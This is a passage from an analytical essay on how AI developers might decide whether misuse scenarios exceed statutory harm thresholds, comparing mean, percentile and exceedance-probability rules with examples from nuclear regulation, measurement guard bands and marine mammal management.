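An analyst whose result lies near or above the guideline can narrow the request to avoid the parts of the plant the model covers badly. The analyst can also refine the model, for example by replacing a deliberately pessimistic assumption with a realistic one, and recalculate. A third option is to add protective measures, or a monitoring programme that would reveal worse performance than the analyst assumed. These options can be combined. Drouin and colleagues do not accept protective measures as a substitute for a proper model. A fire watch, for instance, helps against slow-growing fires but not against a sudden electrical explosion, so the analyst has to know which fires matter.

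The analyst also has to test the model's assumptions. When the mean is well below the guideline, the analyst looks for assumptions that, if wrong, could raise the mean to the guideline. When the mean is near or above the guideline, every relevant source of model uncertainty counts as important, and the analyst must calculate how each affects the result.

One error that Drouin and colleagues warn about makes the mean too low. Suppose a system fails only if two valves both fail, and the analyst has estimated both failure probabilities from the same data. If the data are misleading about one valve, they are misleading about the other in the same direction. Writing X for the shared failure probability, the mean probability that both fail is

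E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X.

If two factors both equal X, the mean of their product is E(X²), but multiplying their means gives only E(X)², which leaves out the variance. An assessor estimating the severity of an AI incident might make the same error by multiplying the mean number of sites an attack reaches by the mean casualties per site, even though both depend on one uncertain judgment about how capable the model is. If both were proportional to one lognormal quantity with a σ of 1, the result would be about 2.7 times too low.

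Scenario A's mean is about 7 percent above the threshold of 50, which would put it in the third band. An assessor following NRC practice would recalculate the mean under other plausible assumptions and record which ones bring it below 50. As shown above, an upper bound of 180 does this, so the assessor should explain in the file why they chose 200.

The discretion a result like this leaves depends on who makes the decision. The NRC has discretion when it reviews a request, so it calls the boundaries between its regions "intentionally blurry". The guidelines are firm for changes that operators approve themselves. An operator whose result is above them cannot claim to have met them, but may send the NRC more information for review. A developer applying its own framework is more like an operator approving its own change, because no agency has to agree that a scenario is out of scope. A developer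 that adopts the mean rule should therefore treat 53 as above 50.

### A limit on frequency and a line in severity

The NRC's guidelines limit how often a given type of event, such as core damage, happens, and the uncertain quantity is that frequency. The AI statutes set a level of harm instead, and the definition includes no frequency. Comparing 53 casualties with a threshold of 50 is therefore a different kind of test from comparing a mean core damage frequency with 10⁻⁴.

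Averaging over uncertainty about an event's frequency gives the probability of the event. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities, that a reactor suffers core damage once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000 years. The mean frequency is about once in 2,000 years, so the chance of core damage next year, given what the engineer knows, is about one in 2,000. A mean severity is a number of casualties, and it doesn't give the chance of crossing the threshold.

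Scenario C has about a 21 percent chance of crossing the casualty line, and scenario E has about a 22 percent chance of crossing the property line. The mean rule includes C but not E because C's worst outcomes are much further above its line. In scenario A, the closest equivalent of the NRC's mean is the exceedance probability of 26 percent, which already averages over what the assessor doesn't know about the incident. NRC practice therefore supports the mean rule less than it first appears to.

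The NRC also has to decide which events a safety assessment must cover, which is closer to deciding what belongs in a developer's framework. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), draft NRC guidance would sort events by the upper 95 percent confidence bound on their frequency. An event whose bound is at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor year would need a traditional conservative analysis, and one whose bound is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ would need only a realistic one. An event whose bound is below 10⁻⁶ would need no analysis unless another regulation required it. The draft rule for choosing which events to examine is thus more cautious than the NRC's existing practice for deciding which increases in risk to accept.

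### The case for expected harm in AI misuse

Some researchers propose using the mean for AI thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm as the basic measure for thresholds on cyber and biological misuse, and cites a 2024 paper by Koessler and others that recommends the same measure.

They also argue that companies describe their thresholds in ways outsiders can't compare. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws without human help. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework instead sets its threshold in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could meet one description without meeting the other. If each company had to translate its threshold into expected harm, an auditor could compare the thresholds and see which assumptions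 made them differ.

Expected harm also has practical advantages. An assessor can add it up across different routes to the same kind of harm, which does not work with medians. It rises if a model makes attacks more frequent, more successful or more damaging. Doubling the harm in the worst tenth of outcomes would raise the mean but not the median.

Anterola and colleagues' cyber model, which uses illustrative inputs, adds up the extra harm from AI across all attacks in a year. They acknowledge that California's law instead concerns property damage from a single incident. A hundred attacks causing $20 million of damage each would produce $2 billion of harm in a year, though each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. For biological misuse, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical estimate. Their argument is a good one for using expected harm to decide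 how strict a company's safeguards should be, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular incident meets the legal definition.

Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "expected harm", which is a mean. A company that promises to act on expected harm would have difficulty defending a median-based assessment to an auditor.

### Scenario C and its upper tail

Scenario C is the hardest test of the mean rule. Its median is 5 casualties and its mean is about 252, five times the threshold. Splitting the distribution at 50 and 500 casualties shows which ranges of outcomes contribute most to the mean.

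| Outcome in scenario C | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 casualties or fewer | 79% | 6 |
| 51 to 500 casualties | 16% | 25 |
| More than 500 casualties | 5% | 221 |
| All outcomes | 100% | 252 |

About 98 percent of the mean comes from outcomes above the statutory threshold, and about 88 percent from outcomes above the assessor's upper bound. More than half comes from outcomes above 10,000 casualties, which have about a one in 300 chance under the estimate.

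The mean therefore depends on the part of the estimate that the assessor knows least about. An assessor might have grounds for a median of 5 and an upper bound of 500, but the figures beyond 500 come from the lognormal formula, which the assessor probably chose for convenience. The mean is also very sensitive to the upper bound. It would be about 895 if the bound were 1,000 and about 85 if the bound were 250. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) says that uncertainties can be so large that the analyst has no confidence that the mean is meaningful.

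A defender of the mean rule can reply that the legislatures were concerned with the tail of the distribution, not with incidents that injure five people. If a statistic stays the same however bad the worst outcomes are, it avoids disputes about the tail but is useless for finding catastrophes. On this view, an assessor who knows little about the tail has a reason to study it rather than leave it out.

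The reply is right that outcomes above 50 should count, but this does not justify the figure of 252. Most of the mean comes from outcomes in the tens of thousands, yet the statutory threshold is 50, and an incident with 600 casualties crosses it just as fully as one with 20,000.

The assessor could reduce the influence of outcomes above 500 casualties by counting each as exactly 500. The outcomes up to 500 contribute about 31 casualties to the mean, and the capped outcomes contribute 5 percent of 500, which is 25. The capped mean is about 56, still above the threshold. If the assessor instead discarded the outcomes above 500 and averaged the rest, the mean would be 31 / 0.95, or about 33, and the scenario would fall out of scope.

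Capping the top 5 percent of outcomes at 500 is easier to defend than discarding them, because discarding treats them as impossible when the assessor gave them a one in twenty chance. Capping keeps that probability and ignores only how far above 500 the outcomes go. Since they are all above 500, the true mean must be higher than the capped mean of 56, whatever the shape of the tail, provided the rest of the estimate is correct. Scenario C therefore stays in scope under the mean rule even if the lognormal curve is unreliable beyond the 95th percentile.

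Scenario A's place in scope under the mean rule is less secure because it depends on the shape of the tail beyond its upper bound of 200. A cap at that bound lowers the mean from 53 to about 42. C's estimate is vaguer but gives a firmer result because its upper bound is ten times the threshold, while A's is only four times. The cap does not protect against a mistake in the upper bound itself. If C's upper bound were 400 instead of 500, its capped mean would be about 47, below the threshold.

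The mean rule also gives developers a reason to report narrow estimates. An estimate as wide as C's would reach the threshold with a median of only one casualty, so the rule can cover scenarios mainly because nobody has studied them. A developer could keep scenario C below the threshold by leaving the median at 5 and claiming an upper bound below about 170. An auditor should therefore ask for the evidence behind the upper bound before checking the arithmetic. A developer that uses the mean rule should record the ordinary mean, the capped mean, and the share of the ordinary mean that comes from outcomes above the upper bound. For scenario C, these are 252 casualties, 56 casualties and 88 percent.

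## Deciding by the upper or lower bound

An assessor can also compare one end of the estimate's interval with the threshold. Under the upper-bound rule, a scenario is in scope if its 95th percentile is above the threshold. Under the lower-bound rule, it is in scope only if its 5th percentile is above the threshold. Scenario A has an upper bound of 200 casualties and a lower bound of 2, so the upper-bound rule includes it and the lower-bound rule excludes it.

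A straddling estimate has one bound on each side of the threshold, so the upper-bound rule includes every straddling scenario and the lower-bound rule excludes them all. The choice of rule decides in advance who bears the risk from uncertainty. The upper-bound rule puts it on the developer, which must address a scenario unless it is at least 95 percent sure that the harm would not pass the threshold. Under the lower-bound rule, the developer can leave a scenario out until it is at least 95 percent sure that the harm would pass the threshold, so the people who might be hurt bear the risk.

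Of the five scenarios, the upper-bound rule excludes only D, which has about a 1.5 percent chance of more than 50 casualties. The lower-bound rule excludes all five. It excludes even scenario B, which has a median of 80 casualties and an 87 percent chance of exceeding 50, because B's lower bound is 40. That is hard to reconcile with a statute about "material risk". The rule requires far more certainty than the word "likely" would, and the state legislatures did not even write "likely". The lower-bound rule does have good uses elsewhere, as the science of measurement shows.

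### Guard bands in measurement

Testing laboratories often have to decide whether a product meets a legal limit when the measurement is uncertain. The standard guide to this problem in metrology, the study of measurement, is JCGM 106, named after the joint committee of international bodies that wrote it. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

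Its simplest decision rule is simple acceptance, under which an item passes if the measured value is within the limit. The laboratory can then mistakenly pass an item whose true value breaks the limit (false acceptance) or fail one whose true value is within it (false rejection). If the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a mistake is about 50 percent whichever way the laboratory decides.

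A guard band reduces the chance of one mistake and increases the chance of the other. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which accredits laboratories, uses the example of a product with a maximum storage temperature of 4.0 °C in UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024). With an invented figure for the uncertainty, the procedure works like this:

1. The laboratory measures the temperature and works out the expanded uncertainty, which is half the width of a 95 percent interval around the reading. Suppose it is 0.5 °C.
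2. It subtracts the expanded uncertainty from the legal limit. The result, 3.5 °C, is the acceptance limit, and the range from 3.5 to 4.0 °C is the guard band.
3. It passes the product only if the reading is 3.5 °C or lower.

The chance of false acceptance is then at most 2.5 percent, reached only when the reading is exactly 3.5 °C. A reading of 3.7 °C fails, although there is about an 88 percent chance that the true temperature is within the legal limit. Metrologists call this procedure guarded acceptance. It protects the consumer but harms the producer by increasing false rejections.

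The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of police officers enforcing a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent of the reading. They want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. On a normal curve, 99.9 percent of the probability lies above a point 3.09 standard deviations below the centre, so the lowest reading that justifies a ticket is

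100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h.

A driver measured at 105 km/h gets no ticket, although there is about a 99 percent chance they were speeding. This is guarded rejection, which people use when they want clear evidence that someone has exceeded a limit before acting against them.

### Guard bands for casualty estimates

Leaving a scenario out of a framework corresponds to accepting a product. A false acceptance leaves out a scenario whose harm would exceed the threshold, and a false rejection includes one whose harm would not. The upper-bound rule is therefore a form of guarded acceptance, and the lower-bound rule a form of guarded rejection.

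The speeding example suggests that the lower-bound rule suits decisions about punishment, such as whether to issue a ticket. A developer that includes a scenario needlessly has only done some extra work. A state attorney general who seeks a penalty is in a position closer to that of the police, and has reason to want clear evidence that the developer broke its own rule. But the developer doesn't have to use that standard of proof when it chooses its scenarios.

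For a lognormal estimate, the guard band is a factor instead of a fixed amount. Scenario A's upper bound is ten times its median. At that width, the upper-bound rule excludes a scenario only if its median is no more than 5 casualties (50 / 10), so the guard band runs from 5 to 50. The table gives the corresponding limits for all five scenarios.

| Scenario | Median | Upper-bound rule includes it if the median is above | Lower-bound rule includes it if the median is above |
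|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 casualties | 5 | 500 |
| B | 80 casualties | 25 | 100 |
| C | 5 casualties | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| D | 20 casualties | 25 | 100 |
| E | $600 million | $333 million | $3 billion |

The median rule is what metrologists call simple acceptance, which laboratories normally use only when the uncertainty is small. UKAS considers a decision that ignores uncertainty altogether "worthless", because nobody knows how likely it is to be wrong. In one example from legal metrology, the expanded uncertainty may be no more than a third of the error that the regulations permit. A third of the casualty line is about 17, and Scenario D's upper bound is 20 casualties above its median, so even D's estimate would be too wide for simple acceptance by that standard. A developer that insists on the median should at least set a maximum width and use another rule for wider estimates.

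The comparison has two limits. Some of the spread in scenario A comes from chance, which no instrument can reduce, whereas a stored product has one true temperature that a better thermometer would measure more closely. Scenario A's guard band is also much wider, taking up nine-tenths of the range below the threshold, while the police radar's adds 7 percent to the speed limit. A guard band that wide largely determines what is in scope, so its width needs a better justification than custom.

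### Safety margins in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also involves margins. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act (*AI Act Documents*). METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, has written a template for the kind of framework the Code requires, and the template includes "appropriate safety margins".

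Such a margin has the same purpose as a guard band, but a developer doesn't have to calculate it the same way. A laboratory derives its guard band from the measurement uncertainty and the largest chance of false acceptance it will tolerate, so anyone with those two figures can check the width. The word "appropriate" specifies neither. One company could allow a margin of 10 percent and another a factor of ten, and both could claim their margins were appropriate. A company could also apply its margin to a model's capabilities, for instance by adding safeguards one level early, and the margin would then not correspond to any percentile of casualties.

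The Code is closer to guarded acceptance in the way it allocates doubt. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something simpler. This provision covers methods of assessment and mitigation, not which scenarios to include, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the upper-bound rule does. A developer that wants to use one framework in Europe and in the American states should specify a percentile for its margin, because an auditor in Illinois could not test whether a margin is "appropriate".

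### How marine biologists chose a percentile

The 95th percentile is a convention. It is the best choice only if wrongly omitting an incident is 19 times as bad as needlessly including one, and nobody has shown that this is true of AI incidents. American marine biologists faced a similar choice in 1994 and settled it by experiment.

The Marine Mammal Protection Act, as Congress amended it that year, limits how many whales, porpoises and seals people may kill by accident while fishing. The yearly limit for a population is

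limit = N_min × ½R × F,

where N_min is a minimum estimate of the population, R is its maximum growth rate, and F is a recovery factor between 0 and 1. The Act requires N_min to provide "reasonable assurance" that the true population is at least that large. It therefore calls for a lower bound, which is the cautious end when the quantity is a number of animals, but it does not specify a percentile.

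Wade (1994), in *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*, simulated the effects of using different percentiles of the survey estimate to set the limit. The simulated habitat could support 10,000 animals, and the conservation goal was to keep the population above about 60 percent of that, the level at which it adds the most animals each year. Populations started at either 30 or 60 percent of capacity. Every four years, a simulated survey produced an estimate with a random error. The surveys' coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.2 in some runs and 0.8 in others. The program calculated the limit from the latest survey and removed roughly that many animals each year for 100 years. Wade ran 1,000 simulations for each combination.

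A percentile passed the 100-year test if it gave a population a 95 percent probability of meeting the goal after 100 years. It passed the 20-year test if a population starting at the goal had the same probability of still meeting it after 20 years. The median passed the 100-year test when the surveys were precise, but imprecise surveys required the 40th percentile or lower for whales and porpoises and the 20th or lower for seals. The 20th percentile also passed the 20-year test, so Wade proposed it for all these animals. According to *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments*, the two federal agencies responsible used simulations to choose the percentile at a workshop in La Jolla, California, in June 1994.

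Earlier simulations had used the 2.5th percentile, and nearly all the populations ended up well above the goal, so fishing would have been restricted more than the animals needed. The 20th percentile looks much less strict, because the true population has a one in five chance of being below it, yet it met the goal with 95 percent probability. The risk of missing the goal is lower than one in five partly because the surveys repeat. An overestimate in one survey allows too many deaths for four years, until the next survey, which may correct it.

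Harbor porpoises in Monterey Bay show how the rule works. Aerial surveys from 2002 to 2007 put the population at 1,492 animals, with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.40. Wade's formula for the 20th percentile of a lognormal estimate is

N_min = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²)).

With these figures, the square root is 0.385, the divisor is e^0.324 or about 1.38, and N_min is 1,079 animals. The 5th percentile would be about 792. With the growth rate and recovery factor that Wade proposed for whales and porpoises, the yearly limit would be about 14 deaths using the 20th percentile, 10 using the 5th, and 19 using the original estimate.

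The agencies still use the 20th percentile, which reduces a less certain estimate by more. NOAA Fisheries (2024) reduced an estimate of 7,492 porpoises off central Oregon, with a CV of 0.421, by 29 percent to 5,332. It reduced an estimate of 15,303 for the stock off northern California and southern Oregon, with a CV of 0.575, by 36 percent to 9,759. A more precise survey therefore usually raises the number of accidental deaths the law allows, which gives the fishing industry a reason to support better surveys.

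An assessor of AI incidents can easily copy Wade's way of handling bad data. Wade tested what would happen if the real number of deaths were twice the estimate, or if the surveys were much less precise than the biologists believed. To allow for such errors, Wade lowered the recovery factor, to 0.65 for whales and porpoises and 0.50 for seals, and left the percentile alone. Wade thus used the percentile to allow for ordinary imprecision and the recovery factor to allow for the possibility that the data were wrong. The assessor cannot repeat Wade's experiment, however, because there is no accepted model of how harm from AI develops, no survey every four years to correct a mistake, and no statutory goal like keeping a population above 60 percent.

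The same test is useful for scenario D. If the true σ is 1.5 times what the experts reported, their 95th percentile is really about the 86th. D's upper bound would reach the threshold if its σ were 0.56 instead of 0.42, about a third larger. An assessor who leaves D out should therefore record why they trust the experts' narrow interval, for example because the experts' earlier intervals contained the right answer about as often as the experts claimed.

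### Bounds in proposals for AI thresholds

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend something close to the upper-bound rule for AI developers. They suggest that a developer check whether either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below its threshold. Uplift is how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend further work with a larger sample.

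The recommendation lets the developer choose between the mean and the upper end. Applied to severity estimates, that choice would decide whether scenario E is covered, since its mean of $750 million is out of scope and its upper end of $1.8 billion is in scope. The advice to collect a larger sample also works better for uplift than for severity. A study with 400 participants gives a narrower interval than one with 40, but there is no sample of scenario A's incident to enlarge, and the part of its spread that comes from chance would remain anyway.

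Raman and colleagues also want the thresholds to be conservative. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the abilities of a human expert. A developer that lowered the threshold and used an upper bound would be applying caution twice. If it halved the casualty line from 50 to 25 and compared the 95th percentile with it, scenario D, whose 95th percentile is 40, would come into scope, although its chance of passing the statutory line is still 1.5 percent. Either precaution may be reasonable, but a developer that uses both should state their combined effect in its framework.

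In a more recent paper on harmonizing thresholds, Anterola and colleagues (2026) propose that developers strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The developer would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate. A lower bound above zero would trigger the stronger safeguards. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result runs from about 3 to 56 percent, so the model would meet the trigger.

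The lower bound was meant to stop one noisy result from deciding the matter, but it does not do so when the threshold is zero. The bound is exactly zero when a model never succeeds, and a single success in ten attempts raises it to about 0.25 percent, which is enough to meet the trigger. The bound would make a difference at a threshold of 5 percent. Two successes in ten would not meet the trigger, because their lower bound is 2.5 percent, but three would, because theirs is 6.7 percent. Anterola and colleagues preferred zero because a developer would have to defend any other number.

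A lower-bound rule can thus be strict if the threshold is low enough, but the public still bears the uncertainty about models that fail the test attempts. A model with no successes in ten attempts does not meet the trigger, yet the same kind of interval allows a true success rate as high as 31 percent. A developer would need about 70 failures in a row to bring the upper end of that interval below 5 percent.

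### Ignorance and scope

The main complaint against the upper-bound rule is that it can put a scenario in scope simply because less is known about it. Scenarios A and D have the same median of 20 casualties, but only A is in scope, and the only difference is that the assessor knows less about A. A developer could fairly object that a lack of research would force it to write mitigations for incidents that may turn out to be small.

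One reply is that A and D carry different risks on the available evidence, since A has a 26 percent chance of exceeding the threshold and D has a 1.5 percent chance. A developer that thinks A is harmless can also try to show it with a study. If the study confirmed the median of 20 and reduced the upper bound from 200 to 50 or less, A would be out of scope.

If the spread in the estimate comes from chance, a study cannot narrow it. About a quarter of such incidents would then cross the threshold, so the developer has a good reason to plan for them.

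Like the mean rule, the upper-bound rule gives developers a reason to understate their uncertainty, but a small understatement has less effect on scenario A. Under the mean rule, reducing A's upper bound from 200 to 180 removes it from scope. The upper-bound rule keeps A in scope until someone claims a bound a quarter as large, which an auditor is more likely to question. Only scenario D's result could change easily, because an upper bound of 51 instead of 40 would bring it into scope.

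A more serious weakness is that the rule ignores outcomes beyond the bound. If an incident had a 96 percent chance of harming nobody and a 4 percent chance of killing a million people, its 95th percentile would be zero and the scenario would be out of scope, even though its mean would be 40,000 deaths. Using the 99th percentile would bring this scenario into scope, but not one where the chance of a million deaths was 0.5 percent. A developer that uses the upper-bound rule should therefore also calculate the mean, and look closely at any scenario where the mean is above the threshold but the upper bound is not.

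### Multiplying bounds

Assessors often build a severity estimate from several factors. For scenario A, these might be the number of sites an attack reaches, the number of people at each site, and the share of them it kills or seriously injures. If the factors are independent, a cautious assessor who multiplies their 95th percentiles will get a figure much higher than the 95th percentile of the harm, because all three are unlikely to be that high at once.

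Suppose the factors are lognormal and each has the same spread, s. On the logarithmic scale, the three bounds together lie 3 × 1.645s above the median. The spread of the product is only √3 × s, because variances add and standard deviations do not. The result is therefore

(3 × 1.645s) / (√3 × s) = √3 × 1.645 ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. With two factors it would be the 99th, and with four about the 99.95th.

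In scenario A, each factor's 95th percentile would be about 3.8 times its median. Multiplying the three ratios gives a factor of 54 and an "upper bound" of about 1,080 casualties, when the correct figure is 200. Scenario A was already in scope, but the same mistake raises scenario D's upper bound from 40 casualties to 66 and wrongly brings it into scope. Prudence is a weak defence of the higher figure, because the amount of extra caution depends on how many factors the assessor happened to use, which nobody chose as a policy. Multiplying the percentiles also builds pessimism into the estimate itself, a practice the court rejected in the right whale case.

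The remedy is to combine the full distributions and take the bound once, at the end. A computer can do this by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. The cyber model of Anterola and colleagues multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, but they acknowledge that they have not yet combined the distributions, so their results are single figures without intervals. If the factors are independent and lognormal, a pocket calculator is enough. The assessor divides each factor's upper bound by its median, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, adds the squares of these logarithms, and takes the square root of the sum. In scenario A, each logarithm is about 1.33, the square root is 2.30, and e^2.30 is 10, which gives the correct upper bound of 200.

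The assessor has to defend any assumption that the factors are independent. If all three depended entirely on one uncertain judgment about how capable the model is, they would all be high together, and the product of the three bounds would be exactly the 95th percentile. If the logarithms of each pair had a correlation of one half, the product would be at about the 98th. An assessor who treats related factors as independent will set the upper bound too low, which could wrongly remove a scenario from scope. The assessor should record the correlation and the reason for choosing it next to the bound.

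## Deciding by the probability of exceeding the line

An assessor can also use the whole estimate to calculate how likely the harm is to exceed the statutory line. Under the exceedance rule, a scenario is in scope if that probability reaches a trigger the developer set in advance. Scenario A has an exceedance probability of about 26 percent, so it is in scope with a trigger of 10 percent but not with one of 50 percent.

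### Calculating the probability

For a lognormal estimate, the assessor calculates how many standard deviations the line is above the median on the logarithmic scale, then looks up the result in a table of the normal curve. In scenario A, the line is ln(50 / 20) / 1.40 ≈ 0.65 standard deviations above the median, so the probability of exceeding it is about 26 percent.

For an estimate of any other shape, the assessor can have a computer draw 10,000 outcomes and count how many exceed 50. In the other four scenarios, the probability of exceeding the line is 87 percent for B, 21 percent for C, 1.5 percent for D and 22 percent for E.

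### Percentile rules are exceedance rules

Every percentile rule is an exceedance rule with a particular trigger. Write H for the harm, L for the line, and q for the percentile with probability k, so that k is 0.95 for the 95th percentile. Then

q > L exactly when P(H ≤ L) < k,

and P(H ≤ L) < k exactly when P(H > L) > 1 − k.

The first statement follows from the definition of a percentile. q is the lowest value that the harm stays at or below with probability k, so q is above L only if the probability that the harm stays at or below L is less than k. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the second statement.

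The 95th percentile is above the line exactly when the probability of exceeding the line is above 5 percent. For the median, that probability must be above 50 percent, and for the 5th percentile, above 95 percent. Using the upper bound instead of the median therefore lowers the trigger from 50 percent to 5 percent. Choosing the width of a guard band also sets the trigger.

The mean rule's trigger falls as the estimate gets wider. For a lognormal estimate, the mean is above the line exactly when the exceedance probability is above 1 − Φ(σ/2). This trigger is about 42 percent for B and D, 37 percent for E, 24 percent for A and 8 percent for C, so the rule can include scenario C but not E, although E is slightly more likely to pass its line. A developer might have good reasons to use a lower trigger for scenarios it understands poorly, but it should choose that trigger openly instead of getting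 it from a formula for the mean.

### The trigger and the costs of a mistake

The assessor can derive the trigger from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let c be the cost of including a scenario whose harm would have stayed below the line, m the cost of omitting one whose harm would have passed it, and p the exceedance probability. Including the scenario is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)c. Omitting it is a mistake with probability p, so its average cost is pm. Including it is cheaper when pm > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

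p > c / (c + m).

If a wrong omission is nine times as bad as a needless inclusion, the trigger is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. Working backwards from a rule's trigger gives the ratio of harms that the rule implies.

| Rule | Trigger probability | Cost of a wrong omission, as a multiple of a needless inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (lower bound) | 95% | 1/19 |
| Median | 50% | 1 |
| 80th percentile | 20% | 4 |
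| 90th percentile | 10% | 9 |
| 95th percentile (upper bound) | 5% | 19 |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 99 |

Few developers would publicly defend the first two rows. At the other end, scenario D belongs in scope only if wrongly omitting it is more than about 66 times as bad as needlessly including it.

The formula has a weakness, which is that m is the same whether the omitted incident harms 51 people or 5,000. An exceedance curve, which gives the probability of passing each of many levels of harm, supplies the missing information. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on the risk that hackers exploit software flaws, describes how to produce one for a company's losses. The method fits a lognormal distribution to a published median and 95th percentile, as scenario A does, and then simulates incidents. The paper warns that this shape understates the extreme tail. The curves for scenarios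 A and C cross between 50 and 100 casualties:

| Probability of more than | Scenario A | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 casualties | 26% | 21% |
| 100 casualties | 13% | 14% |
| 500 casualties | 1.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 casualties | 0.3% | 2.9% |

A developer could set two triggers, such as a 25 percent chance of more than 50 casualties and a 1 percent chance of more than 1,000. Scenario A would meet the first and scenario C the second. Two triggers are less elegant than one, but they let the size of the harm affect what counts as material.

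### Who should set the ratio

The developer pays for needless analysis, but most of the harm from a wrong omission falls on other people, so a developer that worked out c and m from its own accounts would probably choose a trigger too high for everyone else. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, call defining intolerable risk a "societal, not statistical, challenge". They point out that people mostly bear AI cyber risks involuntarily and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards.

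That is an argument for a legislature or regulator to set the ratio. None of the three states has done so, which leaves each developer to choose the ratio in its own framework. The developer can at least publish it in a statement such as "We treat a missed catastrophe as 19 times as bad as a needless inclusion," which outsiders such as legislators and journalists can dispute without knowing any statistics.

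It is harder to settle whether the statutory word "material" can be read as a numerical probability. Jackson and colleagues list it with "meaningful" and "significant" among the vague qualifiers in companies' own safety thresholds, and worry that such words will let the thresholds shift as models improve. They also find that companies' cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities. Regulators in other fields do use explicit probabilities. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). In *Daley*, a court derived a minimum of 50 percent from words that contained no percentage.

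The California Legislature wrote exact figures for computing power, revenue and casualties, so it could have written one for probability. The best reading is that "material" lets a developer adopt a probability threshold but does not set one. If a developer chose 5 percent, a court would not have to accept that figure as the meaning of the statute, but an auditor could check whether the developer applied it to every scenario. The auditor could not do this if the framework only repeated the word "material".

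### Probability given the incident, and probability per year

All the exceedance probabilities so far assume that the incident happens. If scenario A's incident has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the yearly probability of passing the line is

0.01 × 0.256 ≈ 0.0026,

or about 0.26 percent.

The statutory question concerns this overall probability because the definition also covers incidents that have not yet begun. An assessor who considered only the conditional probability, which assumes the incident happens, would treat a far-fetched incident and an almost certain one alike if both would do the same damage.

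The definition does not specify a period, though, so using a yearly probability is the assessor's choice. Over ten years at the same rate, scenario A's probability of passing the line is about 2.5 percent. A longer period makes sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

A trigger that suits the conditional probability can be much too high for the yearly probability. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI substantially increased the number of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza. In its illustrative case, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, an increase it equates with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply roughly two million deaths per epidemic,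 yet a developer with a yearly trigger of 5 percent would leave this scenario out of its framework.

The cost formula gives a more sensible yearly trigger. GovAI equates the 10,000 deaths with $120 billion, or $12 million each, so 51 deaths would cost about $612 million. Suppose including a scenario costs a developer $1 million a year and would certainly prevent the incident. The trigger is then 1 / 613, or about 0.16 percent, and scenario A is in scope at 0.26 percent. If including it would prevent only one such incident in ten, omitting it costs a tenth as much, the trigger rises to about 1.6 percent, and scenario A is out of scope. The example counts every casualty as a death and ignores harm beyond the 51st, so an assessor should not use its figures, but it shows that the trigger depends on how well the mitigations work as well as on how bad the incident is.

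Frequent incidents can have the opposite effect. Scenario D has only a 1.5 percent chance of passing the line each time. If it happened 20 times a year and its spread came entirely from chance, the probability that at least one incident passed the line would be

1 − (1 − 0.0148)^20 ≈ 0.26.

The probability that at least one of the 20 incidents passes the line in a year is 26 percent, yet even the upper-bound rule leaves this scenario out. If the spread came entirely from ignorance, all 20 incidents would do about the same harm, and the yearly probability would stay at 1.5 percent. Using the yearly probability is consistent with the rule against adding separate incidents together, because one incident still has to pass the line by itself.

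An assessor should separately record the probability of exceeding the line if the incident happens, the chance of the incident, and the period that chance covers, because people usually have different evidence for how bad an attack would be and for how likely anyone is to attempt it. If the incident is rare, the assessor should then multiply the two probabilities. If the assessor has no usable figure for the chance of the incident, a trigger based on the conditional probability alone is a reasonable substitute, as long as the assessor records the substitution.

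### Whole distributions from AI risk models

The exceedance rule needs a distribution, and researchers have begun to produce them for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method from the companion paper by Murray and colleagues to nine types of attack. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers define a scenario by its attacker, target and method, such as a moderately capable criminal group using ransomware against a small company.
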